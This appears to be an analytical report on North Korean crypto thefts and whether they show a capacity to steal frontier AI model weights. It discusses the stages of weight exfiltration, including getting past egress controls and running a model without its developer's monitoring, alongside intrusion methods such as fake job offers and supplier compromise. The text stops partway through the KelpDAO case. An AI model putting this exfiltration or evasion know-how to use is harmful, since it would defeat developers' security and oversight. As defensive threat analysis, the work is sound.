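# North Korea's digital asset thefts as evidence that it could steal AI model weights

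## What the thefts are taken to show, and the terms needed to judge it

North Korea runs state hacking units that steal money abroad, mostly cryptocurrency, and the proceeds help pay for its weapons programmes. Sanctions cut the country off from most ordinary trade, so hacking has become one of its main sources of foreign currency. The largest theft that investigators blame on it happened on 29 October 2026, when intruders took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the biggest cryptocurrency exchange (a company that holds and trades digital coins for its customers). The FBI blamed a North Korean operation it calls TraderTraitor, in a statement that Financial Express (2026) printed. Pyongyang denies involvement, according to CNA's *How hacking became a key weapon for sanctions-hit North Korea*.

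Some analysts see this record as a warning for AI companies. An AI company's most valuable secret is usually the weights of its best models, which are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a full copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes weights as priority targets for state intelligence services. Several of its authors work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI developers, and they disclose this interest.

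Recorded Future's *Lazarus Doesn't Need AGI*, a blog post from a company that sells threat intelligence, makes a more specific argument. It says that North Korea relies on hacking for income, so a model that made its operators 20 or 30 per cent more productive would pay for itself directly. It therefore ranks North Korea as the state with the strongest motive to get hold of the next powerful model. The post gives no calculation for the 20 or 30 per cent. It was prompted by an incident in April 2026, when outsiders reached Anthropic's restricted model Claude Mythos through a contractor's employee and a guessed web address. They could use the model on servers they didn't control, but they did not steal its weights. Anthropic could therefore shut them out again, which would not be possible with someone who had copied the weights.

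This report tests the stronger inference, that a state which repeatedly steals hundreds of millions or billions of dollars from companies with strong reasons to guard their money could also steal the weights of a frontier AI model. This is an argument from analogy, so its strength depends on how similar the two kinds of theft are. Both have four steps: getting in, reaching the asset, getting it out, and using it.

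No direct evidence settles the matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, public case of weight theft as of December 2025. RAND (2024), an American research organisation that interviewed 32 experts on the subject, counts one and arguably two leaks of leading models, Meta's in 2023 and Mistral's in 2024, but in both cases people who had legitimately received the files passed them on. The lack of known thefts is weak evidence that none has happened. An exchange notices missing coins within hours, but a developer may not notice that its weights have been copied, because it still has the original. Many of RAND's government interviewees also said that the public never learns of most attacks by well-resourced states.

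The answer matters because developers choose which attackers to defend against. Anthropic's 2025 policy, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), set a security standard meant to protect against organised crime, corporate spies and the company's own staff. Among state programmes, it covered only those that use broad, untargeted techniques, and Anthropic expected to need a stronger standard against state-level thieves. TraderTraitor has aims like a criminal gang's, but it belongs to a state and spends months targeting a single company, so the standard does not cover it.

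### Stealing authority and stealing a file

A cryptocurrency is recorded on a public ledger, or blockchain, which many computers keep synchronised and which shows how many coins each address holds. An exchange holds private keys, the secret numbers used to sign and so authorise transfers, rather than the coins themselves. A wallet is the software or device that stores and uses those keys. The computers that maintain the ledger carry out any transfer with a valid signature, whoever sent it.

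Exchanges therefore keep a hot wallet connected to the internet for daily payments and hold larger reserves in a cold wallet, which stays offline. A signing service, the internal system between the staff and the keys, authorises outgoing transfers. Some wallets also require several people to approve each transfer.

Thieves often find it easier to make the legitimate system sign a transaction than to steal its key. Jayant Dave, a security chief at the firm Check Point, has tracked at least seven major crypto thefts since 2024. He told Shinde (2026), in *Binance heist puts focus on rising cyberattacks by nation-state actors*, that none of the thieves broke the cryptography. Five thefts began with a device, token or session belonging to a staff member or supplier, four involved a supplier, and in four of them people approved the malicious transaction. He said the attackers "target what is allowed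 to ask the vault to open". Seven cases from one vendor are a small sample, but the pattern follows from how the system works. A thief who gains the authority to move funds needs only a signed message to use it, typically a few hundred bytes long and of the kind an exchange sends all day.

Model weights are different because the file itself is what is valuable. A model with a trillion weights takes up one terabyte at one byte per weight, or two terabytes in the many formats that use two bytes. Either is billions of times the size of a transfer message. One of RAND's working assumptions is that frontier models take up terabytes and are growing, which makes an unauthorised copy easier to notice or prevent.

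Stolen authority is also useful inside an AI developer, but it gets the thief less than it would at an exchange. An engineer's login might let an intruder query the model or run jobs on it without letting them read the full weights. RAND notes that most uses of a model do not need free access to the full weights, so a developer can keep them behind an interface that returns only answers. An exchange cannot do quite the same, because its business includes sending coins to strangers.

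### The four links

Getting in means gaining control of a first machine or account at the target or at one of its suppliers. Exchanges and AI developers are exposed in similar ways because both employ engineers whom recruiters pursue, hire remote contractors and run a lot of outside software. That software exposes them to supply-chain intrusions, in which the attacker first compromises software or a supplier that the target trusts. RAND lists 38 routes to a model's weights, including social engineering (tricking staff), placing a candidate in a job, and compromising a supplier. North Korean units have used all three. They also already contact people in the AI industry. Infobae's *Ocho grupos de hackers de Corea del Norte usan IA para atacar* (2026) reported that between 8 and 12 June 2026 a group that Microsoft calls Jade Sleet posed as a recruiter and approached staff in cybersecurity, AI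 and recruitment. The invented employer was a blockchain company, so the episode is evidence that the group can reach such people, but not that it is interested in weights.

Reaching the asset takes lateral movement, which means going from the first compromised machine to others inside the same organisation. Dwell time is how long intruders stay inside before they act or someone finds them. North Korean operators have long been patient. 38 North's *From Digital Kleptocracy to Rogue Crypto-Superpower* (2026) traces the habit to the bank thefts of 2015 to 2017, which followed months of reconnaissance. But some of what they learn inside a company applies only to stealing money. In The Straits Times' *North Korean hackers linked to crypto thefts among world's best, experts say*, Rafe Pilling of the security firm Sophos described the Binance intruders as expert at working out how a company's systems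 and staff approve transfers. At an AI developer, the same people would have to find out where the weights are stored and which machines may read them, and they would face different controls.

The two thefts differ most in exfiltration, which means copying data out of an organisation's systems without permission. Egress control is a limit or check on how much data may leave a network, and to where. A coin thief barely meets it, because a signed transfer is tiny and goes where such messages always go. The nearest equivalent at an exchange is a cap on how much a wallet may pay out in a given time. *Binance hack reveals crypto's uphill battle against hackers* (2026) reports that after the Binance theft Jonathan Alexander, chief technology officer of the blockchain security firm OpenZeppelin, asked why exchanges lack such safeguards and circuit breakers. Beating such a cap would not show that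 a thief could move a terabyte past a network monitor.

The main defence for model weights is to slow the theft down. The scheme in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) aims to increase the time needed to copy weights covertly from minutes or hours to days or years. Slower copying also lengthens the thieves' dwell time, which makes them more likely to be noticed. Most coin thieves run that risk only while they prepare. The Binance thieves took the coins in about 20 minutes, according to The Straits Times' *North Korea's hackers supercharge crypto heists with AI skills*.

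Stolen coins are harder to use than they may look, and stolen weights may be easier. Some companies that issue digital coins can freeze them. *Binance's $6.3 bn hack signals the start of a risky era*, by Yaffe-Bellany and Volz, reports that about $3 billion of the haul was soon frozen, while the thieves moved $2.4 billion beyond any issuer's reach. Weights have no issuer that could freeze them. According to RAND, a thief would still need the model's architecture, the design into which the weights fit, which is harder to keep secret than the weights, and the computing power to run the model. RAND put the cost of that computing power in 2024 at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), but this assumes existing access to suitable chips, which is far from certain for North Korea.

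Because a useful weight theft needs every link, its probability is a product:

P(theft and use) = P(in) × P(reach, once in) × P(out, once reached) × P(use, once out)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that intruders got in nine times out of ten, reached the weights in half of those cases, copied them out in a tenth of those, and could run the model in four-fifths of those. They would succeed in 3.6 per cent of attempts. Even if a long record of successful break-ins justified raising the first figure close to certainty, the total would still be only about 4 per cent.

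Repeated attempts, however, raise the chance of success. Twenty independent attempts with a 5 per cent chance each would give a 64 per cent chance of at least one success. But attempts to steal weights are probably not independent, because there are only a few frontier developers, and one that catches an intruder will usually tighten its defences. Coin thieves have had a whole industry to choose from, and Dave thinks state-linked groups "go where the defence is thinnest". Lists of their thefts also leave out most of the failures, so they do not give a success rate for any one target. The theft from Binance, the largest exchange, is the best single piece of evidence that a rich and well-known company can also be robbed.

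### The units and their names

One intelligence agency, formed in 2009 as the Reconnaissance General Bureau, runs most North Korean hacking. It was renamed in September 2025, and English sources translate the new name in several ways, including General Reconnaissance Information Bureau. Kim Jong-un ordered its expansion in July 2026. Hong Min of the Korea Institute for National Unification sees its cyber role as a mix of gathering intelligence, earning foreign currency and stealing technology, according to The Korea Herald's *N. Korea spy agency's expansion signals new stance toward S. Korea*. On that view, stealing model weights would fall within the bureau's remit.

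| Name | Who uses it, and related names | What it steals |
|---|---|---|
| Lazarus Group | Umbrella name for the bureau's hacking units | Money and data; it has also carried out destructive attacks |
| APT38 | Google's Mandiant; overlaps with BlueNoroff | Money, first through interbank transfer systems |
| TraderTraitor | FBI; also Jade Sleet, UNC4899, Slow Pisces | Coins, in a few very large thefts |
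| UNC1069 | Google | Money; blamed for the 2026 compromise of the Axios software package |
| Andariel | Also Onyx Sleet, UNC614 | Defence and government information; ransomware brings in extra income |
| Kimsuky | Also APT43 | Political and policy intelligence, mainly from officials and researchers |
| Overseas IT workers | CrowdStrike's Famous Chollima covers them, among others | Salaries earned under false names, and employers' data |

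These labels do not match up neatly, partly because security firms build their groups from what they see on their own customers' machines and rarely share the underlying evidence. The firm Expel gave a new cluster its own name because, as its *Inside Lazarus* explains, its analysts could not reliably tell whether an existing name covered the same activity without other vendors' internal intelligence. Google's "UNC" ("uncategorised") labels are also explicitly provisional.

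The meanings of the names also vary over time and between sources. In 2022 the American government used TraderTraitor for a set of malicious trading applications, and later the name came to mean the people behind them. CISA's *North Korea State-Sponsored Cyber Threat*, a list of advisories from the American cyber defence agency, equates that group with Lazarus Group and with APT38. IntelFusions' *North Korea's hacking machine is bigger than Lazarus* (2026) describes how the French firm Sekoia and its partner Kudelski Security instead split the old Lazarus umbrella into six clusters, one of which is Jade Sleet. The two firms use Famous Chollima for the IT-worker operation, whereas CrowdStrike also applies the name to several groups that steal coins with malware.

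Sekoia's *Beyond Lazarus* describes constant reorganisation of the units below the main agencies, which keeps them competing for Kim's favour and makes attribution harder. Analysts at Google Cloud have seen units share tools and targets more since the 2020 pandemic. CyberScoop reports that the security firm DTEX found staff lists that divide the IT workers among the munitions ministry, the education department and the intelligence bureau.

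"North Korea" is therefore too large a unit of analysis for judging whether the thefts show an ability to steal weights. South Korea's military counts about 8,400 cyber personnel, but TraderTraitor may have only a dozen or so members. Michael Barnhart of DTEX says it is staffed by some of the regime's most experienced operators, formerly of APT38. The group's known successes are thefts of money. CoinGeek's *North Korea exploits job market in latest cyberattacks* reports a warning from the cloud security firm Wiz that the group may also be after the crypto industry's intellectual property, but this is a suspected motive, not a documented large theft of files. Andariel and Kimsuky have far more practice in stealing information. An operation against a frontier developer would probably need both kinds of experience, and it is unclear how readily units that compete for Kim's favour would lend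 each other their best people.

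## How much has been stolen, and how it is traced to North Korea

Blockchain analysis firms follow coins across public ledgers and keep lists of thefts. The most recent full count, TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto*, appeared on 30 October 2026, the day after the Binance theft. It counts about $12.8 billion stolen in 100 incidents since 2017, including $7.4 billion in 2026. Chainalysis, a competitor, had counted $6.75 billion by the end of 2025, according to PC Gamer's *North Korea's crypto thieving went into overdrive in 2025* (2026). The security firm CertiK gives the same $6.75 billion in its *DPRK Crypto Threats Report*, but for 263 incidents between 2016 and early 2026. CertiK credits the figures to an independent researcher, Taylor Monahan.

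These totals differ mostly because they cover different years. Without 2026, TRM's total is $5.4 billion, about $1.35 billion below Chainalysis's for roughly the same years. After the Binance theft, Chainalysis updated its estimate to more than $13 billion for 2021 to 2026 (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*).

| Counter | Period | Total | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
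| TRM Labs | 2017 to October 2026 | $12.8 billion | 100 |
| Chainalysis | To the end of 2025 | $6.75 billion | 47 in 2024 alone |
| Chainalysis | 2021 to 2026 | Over $13 billion | Not given |
| CertiK, citing Monahan | 2016 to early 2026 | $6.75 billion | 263 |

### Why the counts differ

The firms count different things. TRM's figures for the first half of 2026 cover only hacks and exploits, not phishing, scams or overseas IT workers' wages, according to CoinGeek's *North Korean hackers stole two-thirds of crypto in 2026* (2026). CertiK says its list is longer because it includes hundreds of small thefts from individuals, company founders and minor projects that most reporting misses.

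Small thefts add many incidents but little money. For 2025, CertiK counts 79 North Korean incidents worth $2.06 billion. Chainalysis counts at least $2.02 billion, from 74 per cent fewer known attacks than before. If the comparison is with the 47 attacks of 2024, Chainalysis counted about a dozen, so CertiK has roughly six times as many incidents but only 2 per cent more money. CertiK's claim that the small thefts together rival the biggest ones does not fit its own figures, since the theft from the exchange Bybit accounts for about $1.5 billion of its $2.06 billion.

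CertiK's overall total also matches Chainalysis's to the nearest $10 million, although it covers a different period and a much longer list of thefts. Independent counts would be unlikely to agree so closely, so one figure probably comes from the other, and their agreement does not confirm either.

Firms also disagree about which thefts were North Korean. Chainalysis declined to tell The Record which other incidents made up its 2025 figure, so outsiders cannot compare its list with TRM's line by line. Differences in how firms price the stolen coins matter much less. Chainalysis values coins at the time of the theft, according to Asia Times. Estimates of the Binance theft run from the exchange's own $6.34 billion (ITPro, *Fake interviews, compromised laptops, and dodgy software packages*) to Elliptic's $6.43 billion (The Block, *Elliptic says Binance hackers swapped stolen tokens for $124M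 in bitcoin*, 2026), a difference of under 2 per cent.

Older official estimates are far lower. South Korea's spy agency said in December 2022 that North Korean hackers had stolen about $1.1 billion over five years, according to Associated Press' *North Korea Denies Involvement in Binance Hack* (2026). Finance.ua's *Хакери з КНДР викрали криптовалюту на $7,4 млрд у 2026 році* reproduces Chainalysis figures that put thefts in 2022 alone at $1.65 billion. Finance.ua takes its figures for earlier years from Chainalysis and its 2026 figure from TRM, so their sum of about $14.2 billion is neither firm's count.

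The companies that produce these numbers sell services to counter the threat they measure. TRM, Chainalysis and Elliptic sell tracing and screening tools to exchanges and governments, and CertiK sells security reviews. Elliptic's comment that one-off wallet checks would miss the Binance laundering also gives customers a reason to buy continuous screening. Rivals can look up the same transfers on the public ledger, which limits how far this commercial interest can distort the amounts. The ledger is much less useful for checking whether North Korea was responsible for a theft.

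### A few thefts make up most of the money

The five largest North Korean thefts in TRM's count total $9.1 billion, about 71 per cent of the total. The victims were Binance, Bybit, the Ronin bridge (a service for moving coins between blockchains) and the exchanges Bitget and DMM Bitcoin. The other 95 incidents average about $39 million each. Binance alone accounts for half of the money stolen since 2017 and 86 per cent of the 2026 figure. With Bitget and two blockchain-based finance platforms, Drift and KelpDAO, the 2026 share is about 99 per cent.

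Totals like these are a poor guide to trends. In July 2026 TRM reported that North Korea had stolen $643 million in the first half of the year, down from about $1.7 billion a year earlier. Two more thefts made 2026 the worst year on record by the end of October. North Korea's share of all stolen cryptocurrency is just as unstable. TRM puts it at 85 per cent for 2026, but it falls to about 44 per cent if Binance is excluded.

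A single large theft can also distort the average. The Korea Times' *North Korea has every incentive to keep stealing crypto, analysts say* reports Chainalysis's finding that the average loss per suspected North Korean attack rose from $50.65 million in 2021 to $185.65 million in 2026. If Chainalysis's total for 2026 is close to TRM's $7.4 billion, that average implies about 40 attacks. The 39 other than Binance would average about $27 million, roughly half the 2021 figure. So the typical attack may have become smaller even though the average loss more than tripled.

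The size of a theft also depends on how much money the thief could reach. Simone Imbrescia of Immunefi, a crypto security company, told The Block that the program used to sweep coins out of a Binance wallet was only about 130 lines long. In her view, the hard part was getting access to a system that could authorise the transfers. Intruders with the same access at an exchange a tenth of the size would have shown the same skill and stolen a tenth of the money. So the jump from $1.5 billion at Bybit to $6.3 billion at Binance is not evidence that the thieves became four times as capable.

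The list of victims is better evidence of North Korea's hacking ability than the sums stolen. Between March 2022 and October 2026, the five largest thefts hit five different companies or networks, all of which held large amounts of other people's money. Five such thefts are hard to explain by luck, without lasting skill at breaking into such places. American authorities blame TraderTraitor for at least four of the five (Ronin, DMM Bitcoin, Bybit and Binance), and those four make up more than two-thirds of TRM's total. If they are right, one small group stole most of the money, and the rest of North Korea's hackers have a much more modest record.

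### How investigators assign a theft

Tracing the money is the method most specific to cryptocurrency. Analysts follow stolen coins from address to address to see whether they mix with the proceeds of an earlier theft. If they do, someone must have controlled both sets of coins, but it may have been a launderer who worked for two different thieves. After the 2022 theft from the exchange FTX, Elliptic found the stolen bitcoin mixed with money from Russian-linked criminal gangs. It took this as a sign of a broker or other go-between with Russian ties, according to Bloomberg's *FTX Hacker’s Methods Point to Russia Connection, Researcher Says* (2023), and called a Russia-linked thief only "a stronger possibility".

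The same doubt applies to North Korea. Michael Barnhart of DTEX told Greig that TraderTraitor hands its coins to Chinese launderers almost at once, so people who think they are watching North Koreans "are actually just watching Chinese launderers at work". UA.News' *Elliptic detects $247 mln movement after Binance hack*, however, reports that in late November Elliptic thought the Binance hackers probably still controlled most of the coins, although the hours at which some coins moved might point to launderers in China. If Barnhart is right, a shared address late in the trail identifies the launderer and only indirectly the thief. Money spent preparing a theft would be clearer evidence, because it moves before any launderer is involved. But the Binance attackers drew theirs from Tornado Cash, a service that mixes many users' coins to hide where they came from.

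Analysts also compare methods to identify who carried out a theft. TRM linked the Binance theft to the group behind Bybit partly because the attackers withdrew funds from Tornado Cash, set up their tools well in advance and used authorisations signed ahead of time. Other criminals could copy each of these methods. CertiK describes all three in the Drift theft too, but attributes it to a different North Korean group, AppleJeus. Similar methods are therefore better evidence that North Korea was responsible than of which North Korean group carried out the theft.

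Malware and the servers that control it can be more distinctive. CertiK lists the malicious programs, false identities and laundering services that each cluster prefers, and investigators can match these against what they find on a victim's machines. However, CertiK also notes that the hackers rarely reuse tools across operations. At Binance they destroyed tools and traces as they went, according to the company's co-chief executive, Richard Teng. Early conclusions can be badly wrong. In at least five big exchange thefts, CertiK says, investigators first suspected an insider because the intruders knew so much about the company.

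Governments can add intelligence that private firms lack, such as intercepted messages or records obtained from service providers. The methods and size of the Ronin theft suggested North Korea was responsible, and the US Treasury confirmed this three weeks later by imposing sanctions on a wallet holding the proceeds. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025), published five days after that theft, blames North Korea but does not explain how the bureau knows. The Japanese National Police Agency's *Alert*, issued jointly with the FBI and the Pentagon's cyber crime centre, attributes the DMM Bitcoin theft to North Korea.

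American authorities have publicly tied at least nine thefts to North Korea. Besides Ronin, DMM Bitcoin, Bybit, KelpDAO and Binance, they include the Harmony bridge and three that SecurityWeek lists, Alphapo, CoinsPaid and Atomic Wallet. The nine total about $9.3 billion. Official findings thus support the attribution of most of the money in the private totals, but the attribution of the many smaller incidents depends mainly on the judgement of the firms that listed them.

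### Bitget, Binance and the dispute over who did it

In September 2026 thieves stole more than $387 million from the exchange Bitget. Euronews' *North Korean hackers suspected in €332.8m crypto heist* (2026) reported the suspicion of North Korea on 28 September, and Bitget also blamed North Korea. A robbed exchange has an interest in blaming a state, since losing to one looks less careless than losing to ordinary criminals.

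After the Binance theft a month later, Chainalysis found links on the ledger between the Binance coins and the proceeds from Bitget, and treated them as evidence that North Korea was behind both thefts. Elliptic cautioned that the overlap involved only a small part of the Binance funds and did not prove that the same people had robbed both exchanges. Linking the thefts could also carry over a mistake, because if investigators had wrongly blamed North Korea for Bitget, a real link would suggest that North Korea had not robbed Binance either.

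The case against North Korea over Binance does not depend on that link. Elliptic itself blames North Korean hackers, as do TRM and Chainalysis. On Saturday 31 October, two days after the theft, the FBI stated without qualification that North Korea was responsible. Radcliffe, in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*, reports that the bureau investigated with the Secret Service and IRS criminal investigators. The FBI also published a list of addresses that it said the thieves were using. Outsiders can use the list to follow the coins, but not to check why the bureau connects them with North Korea.

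President Trump was less definite on the same day, saying "We don't know if it's North Korea" and that if it was, "we'll talk to them about it". He cited no evidence that pointed elsewhere, and he had recently said that he wanted to revive diplomacy with Kim Jong-un. On 3 November Kim's sister, Kim Yo Jong, called the FBI's announcement "a trite provocation" and accused Washington of blindly blaming her country for cyber incidents. North Korea has denied most earlier attacks and would presumably deny this one whether or not it was guilty, so her statement is weak evidence either way.

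The agreement between the firms and the FBI is strong evidence, but weaker than four separate investigations would be. The firms all study the same public ledger, and they already know that North Korea carried out most of the largest recent thefts, so it is the natural first suspect in the next one. One wrong attribution would therefore make another more likely. For Binance, however, nobody has publicly presented evidence for another suspect.

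### The attempts nobody counts

These lists mostly omit failed thefts, because an intruder who is stopped at the first laptop moves no coins and leaves no record on the blockchain. The company has little reason to publicise the attempt and may not know who was behind it. By contrast, the FBI and blockchain analysis firms investigate large thefts. The lists also omit intrusions in which North Korean hackers copied files but took no coins, so even a successful theft of model weights would not appear in them.

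Chainalysis argued that a record year with 74 per cent fewer known attacks "suggests we may be seeing only the most visible portion" of North Korea's activity. The hackers may instead have made fewer attempts and put more work into each, or defenders may have stopped more of them. All three explanations are consistent with the count of known thefts.

Binance has published a rare partial count of attempts. Its security team dealt with the first compromise of an engineer's machine in June 2026. ITPro reports that over the following months the team spotted 57 threats it believed came from North Korea, including fake job interviews and malicious software. If each was a separate attempt and the October theft was the only success, the hackers succeeded about once in 58 tries, or 1.7 per cent of the time. Attempts that nobody noticed would make the rate lower.

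The 57 threats may instead have been parts of one campaign, which would then have succeeded on its only try. The June episode shows how hard it is to tell which reading is right. Binance reset the engineer's credentials, which made the intrusion look like a failure, but the hackers had already learned about the engineer's role and teammates, and they later took over the same engineer's accounts. A patient campaign can therefore have a high success rate even if each approach rarely succeeds. The campaign's success rate matters more to a company deciding how well to protect itself, but a single case cannot establish it.

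## Case reports: Bangladesh Bank, Ronin, DMM Bitcoin, Drift and KelpDAO

Detailed accounts of five thefts between 2016 and 2026 show how a patient campaign runs from the first message to the last transfer. Investigators supporting a criminal charge or companies explaining a loss wrote most of these accounts, and both had reasons to stress some facts over others.

### Bangladesh Bank, 2016

The most detailed account of the Bangladesh Bank theft is *Criminal Complaint* (Shields, 2018), an FBI agent's sworn statement supporting an arrest warrant for Park Jin Hyok, a North Korean programmer. Shields drew on searches of about 1,000 email and social media accounts and on forensic examination of victims' computers.

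Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank, kept dollars in an account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. It sent payment orders over SWIFT, the messaging network through which banks instruct each other to move money. The hackers were researching banks in Bangladesh by October 2014. On 29 January 2015 they wrote to 16 staff addresses at the central bank, posing as a job applicant called Rasel Ahlam and linking to a supposed CV. They sent a second round to ten recipients in February. At least three of the bank's computers tried to download the file. By March the hackers had moved through the network and installed a backdoor, a program that would let them return.

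Shields describes little activity inside the bank between then and January 2016. White and Lee suggest in *The Lazarus heist*, a BBC account, that the hackers needed the time to prepare ways of getting the money out. Accomplices opened four accounts under false names at a Manila branch of the Philippine bank RCBC in May 2015, but those accounts then sat unused for nine months, so such preparation explains only part of the delay. The group may have been busy elsewhere, since Shields links the same people to intrusions at a Vietnamese bank in late 2015 and at a Philippine bank between November 2015 and January 2016.

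The intruders turned to the payment system only in the last six to eleven days before the theft. Shields dates their move to the machine that handled SWIFT messages to 29 January 2016, six days before the theft. They tried at least four times to log in to it, once, apparently by mistake, with the name of a South American currency exchange they were also targeting. Two Reuters reporters, Das and Spicer, saw reports by the security firm FireEye that put the first test log-ins on 24 January. The often repeated "year inside the bank" is the whole time from the first break-in to the theft.

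They also learned how the bank recorded its payments. Bangladesh Bank's system stored each SWIFT message in a database and printed a paper copy, so the intruders' software deleted the records of the false orders and disabled the printer. An outside company kept the Vietnamese bank's records as PDF files, and there the intruders built a different program that altered the files as staff opened them. This tailoring is good evidence that they studied each bank's procedures.

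The thieves sent the orders on the evening of Thursday 4 February, when most of the staff in Dhaka had gone home and the New York Fed was opening. The Fed received 35 orders over about four hours. It rejected all of them because they lacked the names of intermediary banks. The thieves corrected the format and sent 35 again, and five went through automatically.

Weekends and a public holiday delayed the response to the theft. Friday and Saturday are days off in Bangladesh, and the officer on duty on Friday assumed that the printer had broken down, as it had before. Staff got it working only on Saturday, when they found the false orders and the Fed's questions about them. By then it was the weekend in New York, and they wrote to an email address that the Fed checked only on weekdays. Monday was the Lunar New Year holiday in the Philippines, where most of the money had gone. White and Lee estimate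 that the timing gave the thieves five days without interference.

Reuters, the BBC and a Philippine investigative centre, PCIJ (2020), all put the 35 orders at $951 million. Five payments, totalling $101 million, went through. Four of them, of $6 million, $30 million, $20 million and $25 million, reached the Manila accounts, according to The Daily Star's *How millions from the Bangladesh Bank heist disappeared*. These four account for the $81 million loss, about 8.5 per cent of the amount ordered. The fifth, $20 million for a Sri Lankan foundation, came back because the thieves had written "fundation" and the banks handling the payment asked questions.

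The New York Fed did not pay the other 30 orders, worth $850 million. The Manila branch was on Jupiter Street, and Fed staff read the orders closely because Jupiter was also the name of a ship and a shipping company under American sanctions against Iran. A person familiar with the Fed's handling told Das and Spicer that it was a "total fluke" that the whole sum was not paid. That is slightly overstated, because Fed staff had already questioned 12 of the orders on the Thursday, partly because they were payments to individuals. None of the 285 payment orders Bangladesh Bank had sent the Fed in the previous eight months had gone to an individual. Nobody can know whether those doubts alone would have stopped the payments.

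The thieves had therefore learned more about how the bank kept its records than about how it normally made payments. Their 35 payment orders in one morning, mostly to individuals, were unlike the bank's usual traffic of fewer than two a day. The Fed still paid out $101 million because it usually checked for unusual payments a day after making them.

Two weeks after the theft, a SWIFT executive suggested in an email that an insider might have been involved, though SWIFT was defending its own network at the time. In May 2016, a panel appointed by the Bangladeshi government said it suspected some inside involvement but gave no details. The emails and malware that Shields describes are enough to explain the break-in without an insider, though they don't rule one out.

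Shields disclosed much more evidence than the FBI has disclosed for later thefts. The same email accounts and closely related code appeared in attacks on several victims, and the intruders used the same long password at Bangladesh Bank and an African bank. He stated that he was giving only enough evidence to justify an arrest. Park had returned to North Korea before the charges, so no trial has tested the case.

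The complaint is also a rare record of the group's failures. Shields mentions other banks that detected the intruders before any money moved or eventually reversed the payments. The African bank lost about $100 million in 2016 and got it back. Intrusions at the Philippine bank produced no fraudulent transfers. So even in its best-documented period, the group often broke into banks without ending up with their money.

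### Ronin, 2022

The Ronin thieves stole signing keys. Ronin is a blockchain that Sky Mavis built for its online game Axie Infinity, and a bridge connected it to the larger Ethereum blockchain. Withdrawals from the bridge needed signatures from five of nine validators, computers that each held a signing key. Sky Mavis ran four of them. The thieves took control of those four and a fifth run by Axie DAO, an organisation of the game's players and investors, according to the company announcement quoted in Blockworks' *Axie Infinity Developers ‘Made Some Trade-offs’ That Enabled $625M Ronin Breach*.

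According to unnamed sources in The Block's *How a fake job offer took down the world’s most popular crypto*, the attackers got in when an engineer downloaded a fake job offer as a PDF that carried spyware. The passage that The Block quotes from Sky Mavis's post-mortem is vaguer, attributing the breach to targeted fake messages and one compromised employee, who has since left. A company has little reason to publish how its engineer was fooled, and anonymous sources may have grievances, so the details of the job offer are less certain than the loss of the keys.

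The five-of-nine rule gave Ronin little protection because one company, Sky Mavis, held four of the keys. An intruder inside Sky Mavis needed only one more. The company responded by raising the threshold to eight, according to Fortune (2022).

Ronin is also an exception to the rule that coin thefts are discovered within hours. Ronin's *Back to Building* puts the theft of 23 March at 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC (a digital coin pegged to the dollar). Nobody noticed until 29 March, when a user could not withdraw money. The theft was visible on a public ledger for those six days, but nobody was checking the balance.

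### DMM Bitcoin, 2024

DMM Bitcoin, a Japanese exchange, lost 4,502.9 bitcoin, worth $308 million, in May 2024. The attack began two months earlier at Ginco, which made wallet software. SecurityWeek's *FBI Blames North Korea for $308M Cryptocurrency Hack* (2024) reports that a hacker posing as a recruiter on LinkedIn sent a Ginco employee a supposed pre-employment test that contained malicious code.

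The first person the thieves deceived worked for Ginco, not for DMM, the exchange they robbed. DMM could train its own staff and check its own machines, but it had no direct control over how a Ginco employee answered a recruiter. The loss ended DMM's business, and The Hacker News' *Bitcoin Heist* (2024) reports that the exchange shut down that December.

The main account is an alert from the Japanese National Police Agency and its American partners. The agencies wrote it to warn other companies, so it concentrates on the thieves' methods and gives outsiders little with which to check the attribution to TraderTraitor. They added that the group often approaches several employees of one company at the same time, which raises the chance that somebody responds. The Bangladesh Bank thieves used the same tactic nine years earlier, when they emailed 16 addresses at the bank.

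### Drift, April 2026

The attackers prepared the theft from Drift, a trading platform that runs as software on the Solana blockchain, largely through working meetings. Drift's team described it as "an attack six months in the making", according to The Hacker News (2026). *When Hackers Become Coworkers* (2026), a BlockEden.xyz company blog post that draws on Drift's post-mortem, reports that in late 2025 the attackers set up an investment vault on the platform, submitted documents about their trading strategy and joined working sessions with Drift's contributors. Drift staff then met them in person at industry conferences in February and March 2026.

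On 1 April they took over the powers of Drift's Security Council, which could change the platform's settings, and drained about $285 million from the platform's pools. In its first statement, quoted by Garcia (2026), Drift blamed a "novel attack involving durable nonces". Durable nonces are a Solana feature that keeps a signed transaction valid until someone submits it, so an attacker can obtain an approval early and choose when to use it.

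BlockEden.xyz calls the theft a twelve-minute heist. QuiverCrypto, a weak source that appears to be anonymous, reports that the attackers took twelve minutes to seize control and just under two hours to drain the money, so the two figures may describe different stages of the same event. By either account, the theft took less than two hours, after six months of preparation.

Outsiders can check the later stages of the Drift theft much better than the earlier ones. According to Gizmodo (2026), the sequence that TRM Labs and Elliptic pieced together starts only in mid-March 2026, when the attackers moved money through Tornado Cash. The evidence for the months of friendly contact before that comes largely from Drift's own account, and some observers quoted by Gizmodo accuse its team of incompetence or worse. Like Bitget, Drift has an interest in blaming a state. Its account could still be true,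 and Drift had only medium confidence in its attribution to AppleJeus.

If the account is right, the operation needed people who could travel, discuss trading and pass as business partners for months. These skills are different from writing malware, and none of the earlier cases here shows them.

### KelpDAO, April 2026

At KelpDAO the thieves changed the information that the verifier relied on instead of stealing its signing keys. KelpDAO issued a coin called rsETH, which users could move between blockchains over a bridge that ran on software from LayerZero Labs. Before the bridge released coins on one blockchain, a verifier had to confirm that a matching transfer had happened on the other. The verifier queried servers that report the state of a blockchain and signed a confirmation if their answers agreed.

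The fullest account is by LayerZero Labs (2026), with help from the security firms CrowdStrike and Mandiant. On 6 March a LayerZero developer copied a malicious code repository, and within about seven minutes the thieves' software was on the laptop. The repository had "candidate" in its name, so this may have been another fake hiring test. The intruders stole session keys, which keep a user logged in, but did not use them until 30 March. They then explored LayerZero's cloud systems until 16 April and spent two more days moving between machines and altering the programs running on two sets of servers.

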